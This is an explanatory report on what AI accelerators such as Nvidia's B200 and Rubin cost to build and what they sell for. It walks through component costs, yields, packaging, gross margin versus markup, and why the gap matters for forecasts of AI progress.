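# Manufacturing cost and sale price of AI accelerators

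## What separates the cost of an AI accelerator from its price?

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google has its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Both do many calculations in parallel, which suits the repeated matrix multiplications in AI models. According to Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, accelerators are the most expensive item in an AI data centre.

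Accelerators sell for several times what they cost to make. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* that Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chip costs around $6,400 to make, against reported prices of $30,000 to $40,000. Most of the difference goes to Nvidia. But part of the $6,400 is also profit, since the firms that sell Nvidia its memory, silicon and packaging charge more than they spend. The "cost" of an accelerator can therefore mean several different sums, and which one matters depends on the question.

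### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the B200 but owns no chip factories. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) reports that the company hires outside suppliers for every phase of manufacture and does the design work itself. Of its about 42,000 employees in January 2026, 31,000 worked in research and development.

Production begins at a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. The B200's foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. TSMC makes many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Each B200 needs two dies of about 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size that chipmakers produce. Some dies are defective, so the cost of the whole wafer is spread over the working ones, whose share of the total is called the yield. Epoch AI estimates that this step happens roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships.

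The next component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked right beside the dies so that data reaches them quickly enough. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of it. Nvidia buys HBM from all three companies that make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

About eight weeks before shipment, the dies and memory stacks are joined in advanced packaging. TSMC does this with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), for which it collects a second payment. This step is financially risky because, as Epoch AI notes, the dies and memory in a package that fails its test cannot be recovered. Contract manufacturers then do the final assembly and testing. Nvidia names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms it pays for this work.

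Nvidia has now paid the full cost of making the accelerator, and it makes its profit when it sells the product. Some cloud companies and AI developers buy directly from Nvidia, while many other buyers go through server makers and distributors. Sales are concentrated, with one direct customer accounting for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 and another for 14%.

A server builder such as Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise or Supermicro fits the accelerators into servers and racks, adds networking, power and cooling parts, and charges for the complete system. Carpinelli and colleagues also list Hon Hai, which Nvidia pays for assembly, as a server builder. A cloud company buys the finished machines and often rents them out by the GPU-hour. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 65% of that market. An AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic rents much of its computing power, and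 its payments have to cover every company earlier in the chain.

Each supplier's selling price becomes part of its customer's costs. Nvidia's costs include the price it pays SK Hynix for memory, and Microsoft's include the price it pays Nvidia for accelerators.

Google and Amazon take a shorter route with the chips they design for themselves. They pay a manufacturing partner its production cost plus a margin, then put most of the chips straight into their own data centres. For most of these chips no sale price exists at all, at least not one comparable with Nvidia's. (Google has recently begun selling some TPUs to outside customers.)

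Few firms compete at most of these steps. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90% and a single company's share of accelerators at about 86%. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main hardware segments as oligopolies with high profit margins. They point to barriers to entry, especially in manufacturing, where a leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars and the know-how to run it at a good yield is hard to copy.

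### Gross margin and markup

Two numbers describe the gap between cost and price, and people easily confuse them. Gross margin is the share of the sale price left after the cost of the goods sold:

gross margin = (price − cost) / price

Markup is price divided by cost. Rearranging the first formula gives the link between them:

price = cost / (1 − gross margin)

so the markup is 1 / (1 − gross margin).

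| Gross margin | Share of the price that is cost | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2 times cost |
| 75% | 25% | 4 times cost |
| 80% | 20% | 5 times cost |

A 75% gross margin means that the seller adds 300% to its cost, not 75%. Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so its revenue was just under four times its cost of sales.

When margins are high, a small change in margin means a large change in markup. Raising the margin from 75% to 80% raises the markup by a quarter, from four to five. For the same reason, a small error in an estimated cost changes the margin only slightly but changes the markup considerably. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $20 to make instead of $25, the margin is five points higher, and a given sum could build 25% more chips at cost.

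### One more unit, or the average unit

From here on, manufacturing cost means marginal cost, which is what the chip's seller pays to have one more working unit made, including its suppliers' profits. Epoch AI's B200 estimate of this cost covers the dies, memory, packaging, failed packages and the module's other parts. It excludes research, software, networking and the rest of the data centre.

Average cost also spreads fixed spending over all the units sold. Designing an accelerator takes thousands of engineers several years, and this cost is the same whether the company sells a thousand chips or five million.

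Research and development accounts for a real part of the gap between cost and price at Nvidia, but most of the gap remains after including it. In the year to 25 January 2026, the company had revenue of $215.9 billion and a gross margin of 71.1%, so its cost of revenue was about $62.5 billion. It booked $18.5 billion of research and development separately. Revenue was therefore about 3.5 times the cost of revenue, and about 2.7 times the cost of revenue and research combined (own calculation).

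That sum is rough. Nvidia's 2025 research spending went mostly into chips it had not yet sold, and the sales that will cover it may be far larger than that year's. When a company grows fast, its fixed costs shrink quickly relative to its revenue. Nvidia's operating expenses, mostly research, fell from 10.7% of revenue in 2025 to 7.9% in the quarter to October 2026 (own calculation from the two reports).

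The "cost of revenue" in a company's accounts also differs from the cost of making one more chip. Nvidia's includes warranty provisions, tariffs, shipping and write-offs of unsold stock. In early 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for that market, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. The charge lowered the reported gross margin by about two percentage points (own calculation, same year) but did not affect the cost of building another B200.

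Which cost to use depends on the question. Manufacturing cost shows how far the price could fall before the seller lost money on each extra chip. A company that already has a design would also use it to decide how many chips to order. Average cost helps show whether the business can last. A firm that sold every accelerator at manufacturing cost would have nothing left to pay for designing the next one, so a price somewhat above manufacturing cost is not evidence of excess profit.

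### Manufacturing cost and resource cost

The money that Nvidia pays a memory maker covers silicon, electricity, wages and machinery, plus the memory maker's profit. Resource cost is the manufacturing cost minus suppliers' profits. It comes closer to measuring the resources used to produce an accelerator, because profits move money from one company's shareholders to another's without using up materials or labour.

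Margins at successive steps multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suppliers use $100 of resources to make the parts for one accelerator and sell them at a combined gross margin of 50%. The designer pays $200. If the designer then earns a margin of 75%, the accelerator sells for $800:

price = resource cost / ((1 − suppliers' margin) × (1 − designer's margin))

The designer charges four times its own cost, which is eight times the resource cost. If the designer gave up its entire margin, the price would fall only to $200. For the price to reach $100, the designer's suppliers would also have to give up their margins, willingly or not.

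Resource cost is harder to pin down than manufacturing cost. Suppliers have to pay for research too, so their gross margins are not all profit. They also buy from companies that earn margins of their own, as TSMC does when it buys machines from ASML and Applied Materials, so anyone subtracting profits has to decide how far back in the supply chain to go. Finally, an existing chip plant with spare capacity can make another wafer at little extra cost, while a new plant has to recover the cost of its construction.

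Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, Epoch AI estimates. If a packaging line is full, making one more accelerator for Nvidia means making one fewer for someone else. A high supplier margin may then be a scarcity rent, a profit that exists because supply cannot grow quickly enough to meet demand. Or it may come from market power, a seller's ability to hold its price above cost because buyers lack good alternatives. The supplier's accounts look the same in both cases, but new factories reduce a scarcity rent, while only better alternatives reduce market power.

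### Why forecasts of AI progress depend on the difference

Forecasters care about accelerators because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI progress. Costs inside the supply chain are mostly secret, but sale prices often become known, so forecasters usually measure hardware progress by price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of sale price buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) plots this measure using inflation-adjusted purchase prices. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025.

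For some purposes the sale price is the right figure. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) estimates the stock of compute by multiplying the money invested by the performance each dollar buys. Buyers really did pay those prices, margins included, so the method can count the chips correctly. The trouble starts when someone reads the same trend as a record of how fast the technology is improving, or extends it into a future where margins may be different. The two measures are tied together:

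performance per dollar of price = performance per dollar of manufacturing cost / markup

If engineers double an accelerator's performance per dollar of manufacturing cost while the ratio of its price to that cost also doubles, buyers get the same performance per dollar as before.

Epoch AI prices Nvidia's H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The lower price, together with inflation, raised the chip's measured performance per dollar by about a quarter, although Epoch AI used the same H100 specifications throughout. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e had about 2.5 times the measured performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 (own calculation from Epoch AI's figures). Good engineering may well explain some of that lead, but some of it arises because Epoch AI counts Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partner and Nvidia's at what Nvidia charges its customers,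 a difference that Epoch AI itself warns about.

Some forecasting models also use prices as a starting point. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, starts from an H100 that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and is priced at about $40,000. Over a year, that is roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, which the model rounds to 10¹⁸. Using Epoch AI's 2025 price would raise the figure by about half. Using the chip's cost instead of its price would quadruple it, assuming a 75% margin. A factor of four is small relative to the model's ceiling of 10²³, but it equals about three and a half years of progress in price-performance at the 2023–2025 rate of 49% a year (own calculation).

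That matters most if takeoff is fast. A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement or the growth of the economy that supports it. In a fast one, changes that would otherwise take decades might take a few years or less.

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) asks how quickly AI might improve as it nears and passes human level. The longer report, on the website of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates the speed by simulating software research, hardware research and rising spending on training. A change in margins is separate from all three. It would change how much compute the same spending buys without better chips, and it could in principle happen faster than engineers can bring out a new generation.

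## What does it cost to build one accelerator?

Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to build, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300. Nvidia does not publish this cost, so Epoch AI priced the parts separately, using company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports.

| Item | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 192 GB at $14–17 per GB |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | Nvidia's likely share of TSMC's packaging revenue, divided by the number of Blackwell chips |
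| Losses from failed packages | $1,000 | 65–95% of packages work |
| Two logic dies | $900 | $17,000 per wafer; 40–70% of dies work |
| Other parts | $500 | Power delivery, circuit board, final assembly and testing |

Memory makes up almost half the cost of building an accelerator, and the logic dies, which do all of its calculating, make up about a seventh.

### From a wafer to two working dies

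The cost of a die depends on how many working ones TSMC gets from a wafer, which is 300 mm across. Epoch AI treats the outer 3 mm as unusable, which leaves a circle 294 mm wide with an area of about 67,900 square millimetres. Dividing by 800, the approximate area of one B200 die, gives 85. But rectangles do not fit neatly into a circle, and a common approximation subtracts the ones lost around the rim:

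dies per wafer ≈ π × d² / (4 × A) − π × d / √(2 × A)

Here d is the usable diameter and A is the area of one die. For the B200 the formula gives 85 − 23, or 62 dies.

If all 62 dies worked, each would cost $274. At a yield of 60%, only about 37 work, so the price of the whole wafer is divided among them. Each working die then costs about $457, and a pair costs $914 (own calculation, 2025 inputs), which is close to Epoch AI's figure of $900. The pair would cost about $780 at a 70% yield and $1,370 at 40%.

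Yields are this low because the dies are so large. A single defect can ruin a die, and a bigger die is more likely to contain one. The simplest textbook model assumes that defects fall at random:

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre. A 60% yield on an 8 cm² die implies about 0.064 defects per square centimetre. With the same defect rate, a die half that size would have a yield of 77%, and one twice the size would have a yield of 36% (own calculation).

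The B200 has two dies because a single die of twice the size would exceed the area that a lithography machine can expose at once. Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024) point out in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* that Nvidia's earlier data-centre GPUs got their extra transistors by moving to a finer manufacturing process. Blackwell stayed on the previous generation's 4-nanometre process, so Nvidia had to double the amount of silicon.

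Designers can also make some imperfect dies usable by building in spares. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia prints 91 cores on its Vera processor and uses 88, so a die with a faulty core can still be usable. The relevant yield for cost is therefore the share of dies Nvidia can sell, which may be well above the share with no defects.

### What a failed package destroys

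A B200 package connects two logic dies and eight stacks of memory. In older CoWoS packages, the dies and memory sit on a single sheet of silicon, called an interposer, that carries signals between them. Accelerators were outgrowing that design by 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, because larger interposers are harder to handle and more of them fail. Blackwell was the first major high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, which connects the dies and memory through small silicon bridges set into an organic layer.

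All ten pieces have to work after assembly. If TSMC attached each one successfully a hypothetical 98% of the time, only 82% of the packages would work. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield between 65% and 95%.

Suppose TSMC assembles 100 packages and 80 of them work. Each of the 20 failures destroys about $3,800 of dies and memory, for a total of $76,000. Spread over the 80 good packages, that adds $950 to the cost of each. In general:

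loss per working package = (cost of dies + cost of memory) × (1 / packaging yield − 1)

The loss is $200 at a 95% yield and about $2,050 at 65% (own calculation, 2025 inputs). Epoch AI's central figure of $1,000 corresponds to a yield of about 79%, and its range of $420 to $1,700 corresponds to yields of about 90% to 69%.

Memory accounts for about three-quarters of the value lost to failures. Higher memory prices therefore raise the cost of a B200 through both the memory in the working accelerator and the memory lost in failed ones.

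Epoch AI applies the loss only to dies and memory. It excludes the other parts because assemblers mount them after the package has passed its test. It also excludes TSMC's packaging fee, which it calculates by dividing revenue by the number of good packages, so the fee already includes the cost of the bad ones.

Packaging yields were poor when Blackwell production began. Changing one of the masks, the templates for printing circuits, fixed the main problem by late 2024, and yields kept improving through 2025. Epoch AI still estimates that they are below the 95–99% yields of the older CoWoS process. At a 90% packaging yield, a B200 would cost about $5,800 to build (our calculation, with other inputs unchanged).

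### Packaging cost, inferred from TSMC's revenue

For the packaging fee itself, Epoch AI had no price to start from. It worked down from TSMC's total revenue:

1. Take the share of that revenue that comes from advanced packaging.
2. Assume that CoWoS brings in 70–85% of it.
3. Give Nvidia 63–70% of the CoWoS revenue, in line with its reported share of CoWoS capacity.
4. Raise Nvidia's part by anything up to 30%, because Blackwell packages are large and probably cost more per wafer than other customers' do.
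5. Divide by 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell units, allowing for packaging that costs 25–40% more on Blackwell Ultra, the version with more memory.

This is the weakest step in the estimate, because each share is uncertain and multiplying them compounds the errors. Using all the low assumptions in steps 2 to 5 gives a fee barely half as large as using all the high ones, even without the Blackwell Ultra allowance (own calculation). Nobody publishes Nvidia's share of the revenue, so step 3 uses analysts' figures for its share of the wafers that TSMC packages instead. Step 5 could make the answer too high, since some of Nvidia's CoWoS spending in 2025 went on older chips such as the H200.

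The price of a CoWoS-L wafer gives a rough check on the $1,100 packaging fee derived from TSMC's revenue. Epoch AI's newer dataset on chip components uses $17,000 per wafer. Two B200 dies with four memory stacks along each side need an area of about 50 by 55 mm, and a wafer fits 16 such rectangles in a regular grid. If 80–90% of them work, each good package costs about $1,200 to $1,300 (own calculation, 2025 inputs), slightly more than the revenue-based figure. The wafer price is also an estimate, but a 20% error in the packaging fee would change the cost of a B200 by only $220, or about 3%.

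### How much each assumption matters

Epoch AI combined its ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates what a B200 would cost to build with those values, and repeats this many times. It draws likelier values more often. For die yield, Epoch AI used a triangular distribution that peaks at 60% and falls to zero at 40% and 70%. The distribution for memory cost peaks at $15 per gigabyte.

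A B200 costs about $5,300 to build if every yield and the memory price are at their best values, and about $8,700 if they are all at their worst (own calculation, with packaging and other parts fixed). The simulation gives a narrower range because it seldom picks all the worst values for the same accelerator.

Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most (own calculation, 2025 inputs, starting from a packaging yield of 79%):

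| Input changed | Cost of a B200 |
|---|---|
| None | $6,400 |
| Die yield of 70% or 40% | $6,200 or $7,000 |
| Packaging yield of 95% or 65% | $5,600 or $7,400 |
| Memory at $14 or $17 per GB | $6,200 or $6,900 |
| Wafer price 20% higher | $6,600 |
| Packaging fee 20% higher | $6,600 |
| Memory at $30 per GB (double) | $10,000 |

Doubling the memory price would raise the total cost by 57%, or about $3,650. Of that, $2,880 is for the working accelerator's own memory and about $770 is for memory lost in failed packages. Doubling the price of TSMC's wafers would add about $1,160.

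Memory is also the part of the estimate most open to challenge. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a BofA Global Research estimate of $11.26 per gigabyte for the B200's memory, well below the $14 at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. At that price, the accelerator would cost about $5,500, below the estimated range of $5,700 to $7,300. Buyers negotiate memory contracts individually, and large or long orders can get quite different prices. The Monte Carlo range covers only the input values that Epoch AI thought plausible.

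Samsung and SK Hynix have since reportedly raised their 2026 prices for HBM3E, the generation of memory in the B200, by nearly 20%, according to the investor newsletter Street Signal's *HBM Is Not an NVIDIA Margin Problem—Yet* (2026). A 20% rise adds $576 to the cost of a B200 in the newsletter's calculation, which omits the memory lost in failed packages. Including that memory brings the increase to about $730 at a 79% packaging yield (own calculation). With memory 20% more expensive but a packaging yield of 90%, a B200 costs about $6,500, almost the same as in the original estimate.

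### Two outside checks

In 2024, soon after Nvidia announced the B200, the investment firm Raymond James estimated its manufacturing cost at around $6,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000* and TechRadar both reported the figure, crediting the same social-media account. The estimate is close to Epoch AI's total but only weakly supports it, because neither article gives a breakdown and Nvidia had not yet made the B200 in volume. The two totals also may not be fully independent, since Epoch AI took some of its component prices from analysts.

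Better evidence would come from a teardown, in which engineers take apart a finished B200 and identify and price every part. Epoch AI used teardown-based prices for some inputs, but its total comes from a model. Even a teardown could not reveal Nvidia's contract price for memory or how many packages failed during manufacturing.

Nvidia's accounts provide a firmer test, though for a different chip, the H20. Companies record unsold stock at what it cost to make, and Nvidia's charge over the H20 export restrictions included a $1.9 billion write-down of stock. Epoch AI divided the write-down by its own estimate of the H20's manufacturing cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches separate reports of how many H20s the restrictions left unsold. Dividing the write-down by that range gives a cost to Nvidia of roughly $2,700 to $3,200 per chip (own calculation, 2025 inputs).

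The result suggests that Epoch AI's method is roughly accurate for an older accelerator with a single large die and a mature packaging process. It cannot confirm the packaging yield for Blackwell, the input that could change the B200's estimated cost the most within Epoch AI's ranges. The dollar figure may also include some unfinished chips.

### What the $6,400 leaves out

Epoch AI explains that the estimate covers only the accelerator module and excludes the processors that run alongside the accelerators. Most Blackwell chips reach customers inside trays, boards or complete racks, whose other components add to Nvidia's costs.

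For average cost, development is the largest omission. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put spending on the company's modern GPU architectures and designs at more than $10 billion. Dividing $10 billion by Epoch AI's figure of 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell units gives $2,000 to $2,200 per accelerator (own calculation).

### Memory's growing share

Beyond the B200, Epoch AI has estimated component costs for accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and multiplied them by the number of each chip produced to estimate the four companies' total spending on components. Memory's share of this spending rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

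| Component | Q1 2024 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

The ranges in brackets come from varying one component's cost while holding the others at Epoch AI's central values. The 2024 and 2025 ranges for memory's share do not overlap. They do overlap (42–62% in 2024 and 54–73% in 2025) if memory is set to one extreme and every other component to the opposite extreme. But for memory's share not to have risen, Epoch AI would have to have underestimated memory costs in 2024 and overestimated them in 2025, with the reverse errors for the other components. Most plausible mistakes would affect both years in the same direction.

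Total spending on components rose from $22.0 billion in 2024 to $52.1 billion in 2025, and spending on every component grew. Memory rose from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion, logic dies from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion, and packaging from $4.0 billion to $8.3 billion. Epoch AI attributes much of the growth in Nvidia's memory purchases to the larger amount of memory in each chip. The B300 (Blackwell Ultra) has 288 GB, compared with 80 GB in the H100.

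Memory's share is 63% in the four-company figures but 45% for the B200, partly because the two estimates treat losses from failed packages differently. The B200 estimate lists these losses separately, whereas the four-company figures count lost memory as memory and lost dies as logic. Allocating the B200's losses in the same way raises memory's share to 57% (own calculation, 2025 inputs).

The rest of the gap comes largely from the B300, which made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales in the last quarter of 2025. It has two dies like the B200's, but 50% more memory. Assuming memory at $15 per gigabyte, a packaging yield of 90% and Epoch AI's 25–40% premium on packaging, a B300 costs about $7,700 to $7,900 to build, just over 60% of which is memory (own calculation, 2025 inputs). Nvidia accounted for 77% of the four companies' component spending that quarter, so the combined shares mostly reflect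 its products.

Epoch AI's component spending totals for Google and Amazon are somewhat lower than the companies' manufacturing costs, because the totals exclude what manufacturing partners charge on top of the components.

### What a Rubin accelerator costs

The most widely quoted "cost" of Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, is a purchase price. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, with each GPU at $55,000. PC Gamer notes that these figures are what cloud providers pay and probably include a hefty markup on each item, although the Tom's Hardware headline describes the total as the cost to build the system and other coverage calls it a "bill of materials".

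Estimates of Nvidia's own cost are scarcer and less reliable. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives $38,902 for a module with two Rubin GPUs and a Vera processor, but does not name a source. Its memory figure appears to include the high-bandwidth memory for only one of the two GPUs. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026) relays figures from the brokerage GF Securities that are also inconsistent. Memory supposedly makes up 29% of the rack's $2.1 million parts cost, or about $0.6 million, yet the memory attached to the rack's Vera processors alone comes to about $1.2 million.

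The B200 method gives a more transparent answer, because Rubin has much the same structure. It combines two dies of nearly the largest printable size with eight stacks of memory, as Chu and colleagues describe. The differences that affect cost are these:

- **Dies.** Rubin's main dies use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI's central price for such a wafer is $20,000. With 62 dies per wafer and a 60% yield, the pair costs about $1,100.
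- **Memory.** Rubin has 288 GB of HBM4, a newer generation. BofA's price of $18.40 per gigabyte, which Mujtaba reports, makes that $5,300. Digital Citizen's figure for one GPU is similar, at $4,943.
- **Packaging.** Rubin moves its input and output circuits onto separate small dies, so the package is at least as complex as Blackwell Ultra's. Epoch AI's premium for Blackwell Ultra suggests about $1,500.
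- **Other parts.** Morgan Stanley puts the base layer beneath the package at $200, up from $100 for Blackwell, according to Longport. Rubin also has a stiffener and a two-piece lid to prevent warping. An allowance of $600 covers the $500 of other parts in a B200 and the dearer base layer.

| Item | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $900 | $1,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | $5,300 |
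| Packaging | $1,100 | $1,500 |
| Losses from failed packages | $1,000 | $700–1,700 |
| Other parts | $500 | $600 |
| Total | $6,400 | $9,200–10,200 |

The figures in the Rubin column are this report's own rough estimates, based on 2025 and mid-2026 inputs and packaging yields between 79% and 90%. They are probably a little low because they leave out the small input and output dies and the stiffener. Yields on the new process are also unknown, but if only half of the main dies worked, the total would rise by less than $300.

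The price of memory matters far more. *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* (Zafar) reports a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that HBM4 could reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027. At that price, the memory in one Rubin GPU would cost about $15,300, and the whole accelerator would cost between $20,000 and $23,000 (own calculation). Memory, including the memory lost when packages fail, would make up about 85% of the total.

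## What do buyers pay, and how much of it does Nvidia keep?

At $35,000, the middle of the reported range, a B200 sells for about five and a half times the $6,400 it costs to build, a gross margin of 82%. The margin would be 79% at $30,000 and 84% at $40,000 (own calculation, 2025 inputs). But most customers buy Blackwell chips inside a larger system, and Nvidia's accounts combine the chips with everything else it sells.

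### One accelerator, several prices

Nvidia does not publish the prices its large customers pay. According to Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, the company reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026 but gave no shipment count or average selling price for its new Rubin systems. Most of the available prices come from resellers and analysts, and they are for different products.

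| What the buyer gets | Reported price | Price per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 module | $30,000–40,000 | $30,000–40,000 |
| DGX B200, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server | About $500,000 (resellers, 2025) | About $63,000 |
| Blackwell rack with 72 GPUs | About $3 million (HSBC estimate, 2024) | About $42,000 |
| Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs | $7.8 million (Morgan Stanley estimate, 2026) | About $108,000 |
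| The same rack at a higher forecast price | $9.1 million (Bernstein) | About $126,000 |

The last column divides the system's price by its number of accelerators (own calculation). For a server or rack, the result also includes processors, ordinary memory, networking and cooling. Morgan Stanley priced each Rubin GPU at $55,000, so the 72 GPUs account for $4.0 million of the $7.8 million rack. Dividing the rack's full price by 72 gives about $108,000, nearly twice the price of the GPU alone.

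Price also depends on the size of the order. The DGX server costs about 50% more per accelerator than the Blackwell rack, even though the rack has more networking. The DGX figure is a reseller's asking price for a single machine, including the reseller's margin. The rack figure is HSBC's estimate, made before Nvidia had shipped any, for a system that cloud companies order by the thousand.

Nvidia has given one set of figures of its own, in its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, for a planned campus in Ohio that will house computers for OpenAI. Each generation of equipment there could mean about 1.5 million GPUs and $150–200 billion of revenue for Nvidia, or $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including its share of the surrounding system (own calculation, August 2026 inputs). Morgan Stanley's rack estimate falls within that range. This supports the estimate only loosely, because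 the first buildings should open in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, when it may be selling a later generation than Rubin.

At a price of $55,000, a Rubin GPU that costs $9,200 to $10,200 to build earns a margin of 81–83%, about the same as a B200. If memory reached the price Bernstein forecasts for 2027 and Nvidia still charged $55,000, the margin would fall to 58–64% (own calculation, mid-2026 inputs).

### Paying by the hour

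Many AI developers rent accelerators by the hour instead of buying them. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, listed an eight-GPU B200 server at $68.80 an hour in 2025, or $8.60 per GPU. Customers who commit to a year or more usually pay much less.

To compare a rental rate with a purchase price, spread the purchase price over the hours that the machine earns money:

hardware cost per rented hour = purchase price / (years of use × 8,760 × share of hours rented)

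If a GPU lasts five years and customers rent it 80% of the time, it brings in rent for about 35,000 hours. At the DGX price of $63,000 per GPU, the hardware costs $1.80 per rented hour. The B200 module, priced at $35,000, accounts for $1.00 of that, including 18 cents for manufacturing it (own calculation, 2025 inputs). The rest of the rent has to cover electricity, the building, staff and interest, and leaves the cloud company a profit if it has enough customers.

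Rental rates are a poor guide to what chips cost. They can fall when too many GPUs are for rent, or rise during a shortage, while Nvidia's price and manufacturing cost stay the same. The hourly cost also depends on how long the server is assumed to last. The same server costs $3.00 an hour over three years instead of five.

### Nvidia's margin since 2020

Company accounts are more reliable than reported prices, though less specific. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of calendar 2025. The figures below for fiscal 2020 to 2024 come from Nvidia's annual reports, those for fiscal 2025 and 2026 from its February annual results (Nvidia, 2026), and the half-year figures from its August results (Nvidia, 2026).

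| Fiscal year | Revenue | Gross margin | Research as a share of gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $10.9 billion | 62.0% | 42% |
| 2021 | $16.7 billion | 62.3% | 38% |
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | 64.9% | 30% |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | 56.9% | 48% |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | 72.7% | 20% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | 75.0% | 13% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | 71.1% | 12% |
| 2027, first half | $177.8 billion | 75.0% | 10% |

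Over the period, the margin rose by 13 percentage points, raising the markup from 2.6 times cost to four times. Some of the increase came from selling different products. In fiscal 2020 Nvidia mainly made graphics cards for games and got about a quarter of its revenue from data centres. By October 2026 that share was 93%. The table therefore doesn't show how much the markup on accelerators alone has changed.

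The first dip, in fiscal 2023, came mostly from unsold stock. Demand for gaming cards slumped and data-centre sales in China fell short of expectations, so Nvidia took about $2.2 billion in charges for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer expected to need. Without those charges, the margin would have been about 65%, the same as the year before (own calculation).

Demand for AI accelerators then rose sharply. In March 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that Nvidia's gross margin on the H100, its main accelerator at the time, was above 85%.

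Nvidia's margin dipped in fiscal 2026 for two reasons. The $4.5 billion H20 charge fell in the quarter to April 2025 and pulled that quarter's margin down to 60.5%. Without the charge, it would have been about 71% (own calculation), still well below the 74.6% for the quarter to October 2024 listed in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*. The rest of the drop came as Nvidia moved from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell. Early Blackwell packages failed more often, and Nvidia mostly sold Blackwell in more complicated systems. As production settled down, the margin recovered to 72.4%, 73.4% and 75.0% in the quarters ending in July 2025, October 2025 and January 2026.

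In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, above its forecast of 74%. About $20 billion of the revenue came from Vera Rubin systems (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), so most of the quarter's sales were still Blackwell.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027, on revenue of about $130 billion, according to the outlook reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). That implies a cost of revenue near $37 billion, up 27% on the previous quarter, while revenue rises 12% (own calculation). On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, finance chief Colette Kress blamed memory prices for the expected decline and forecast a margin of 72–73% for fiscal 2028. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, described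 the margin reset as ripping the Band-Aid off in an interview reported in Moriarty's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (2026).

### The price rise planned for early 2027

Kress tied the partial recovery in fiscal 2028 to price increases that take effect in that year's first quarter, which begins around February 2027. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia planned to charge over 15% more for Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell servers, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026).

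A falling margin sounds as if Nvidia will earn less on each system. With a price rise of that size, it would probably earn more. Take a system that sells for $100 at the October 2026 margin:

| | October 2026 | After a 15% price rise, at a 72.5% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100.00 | $115.00 |
| Cost | $25.20 | $31.60 |
| Gross profit | $74.80 | $83.40 |

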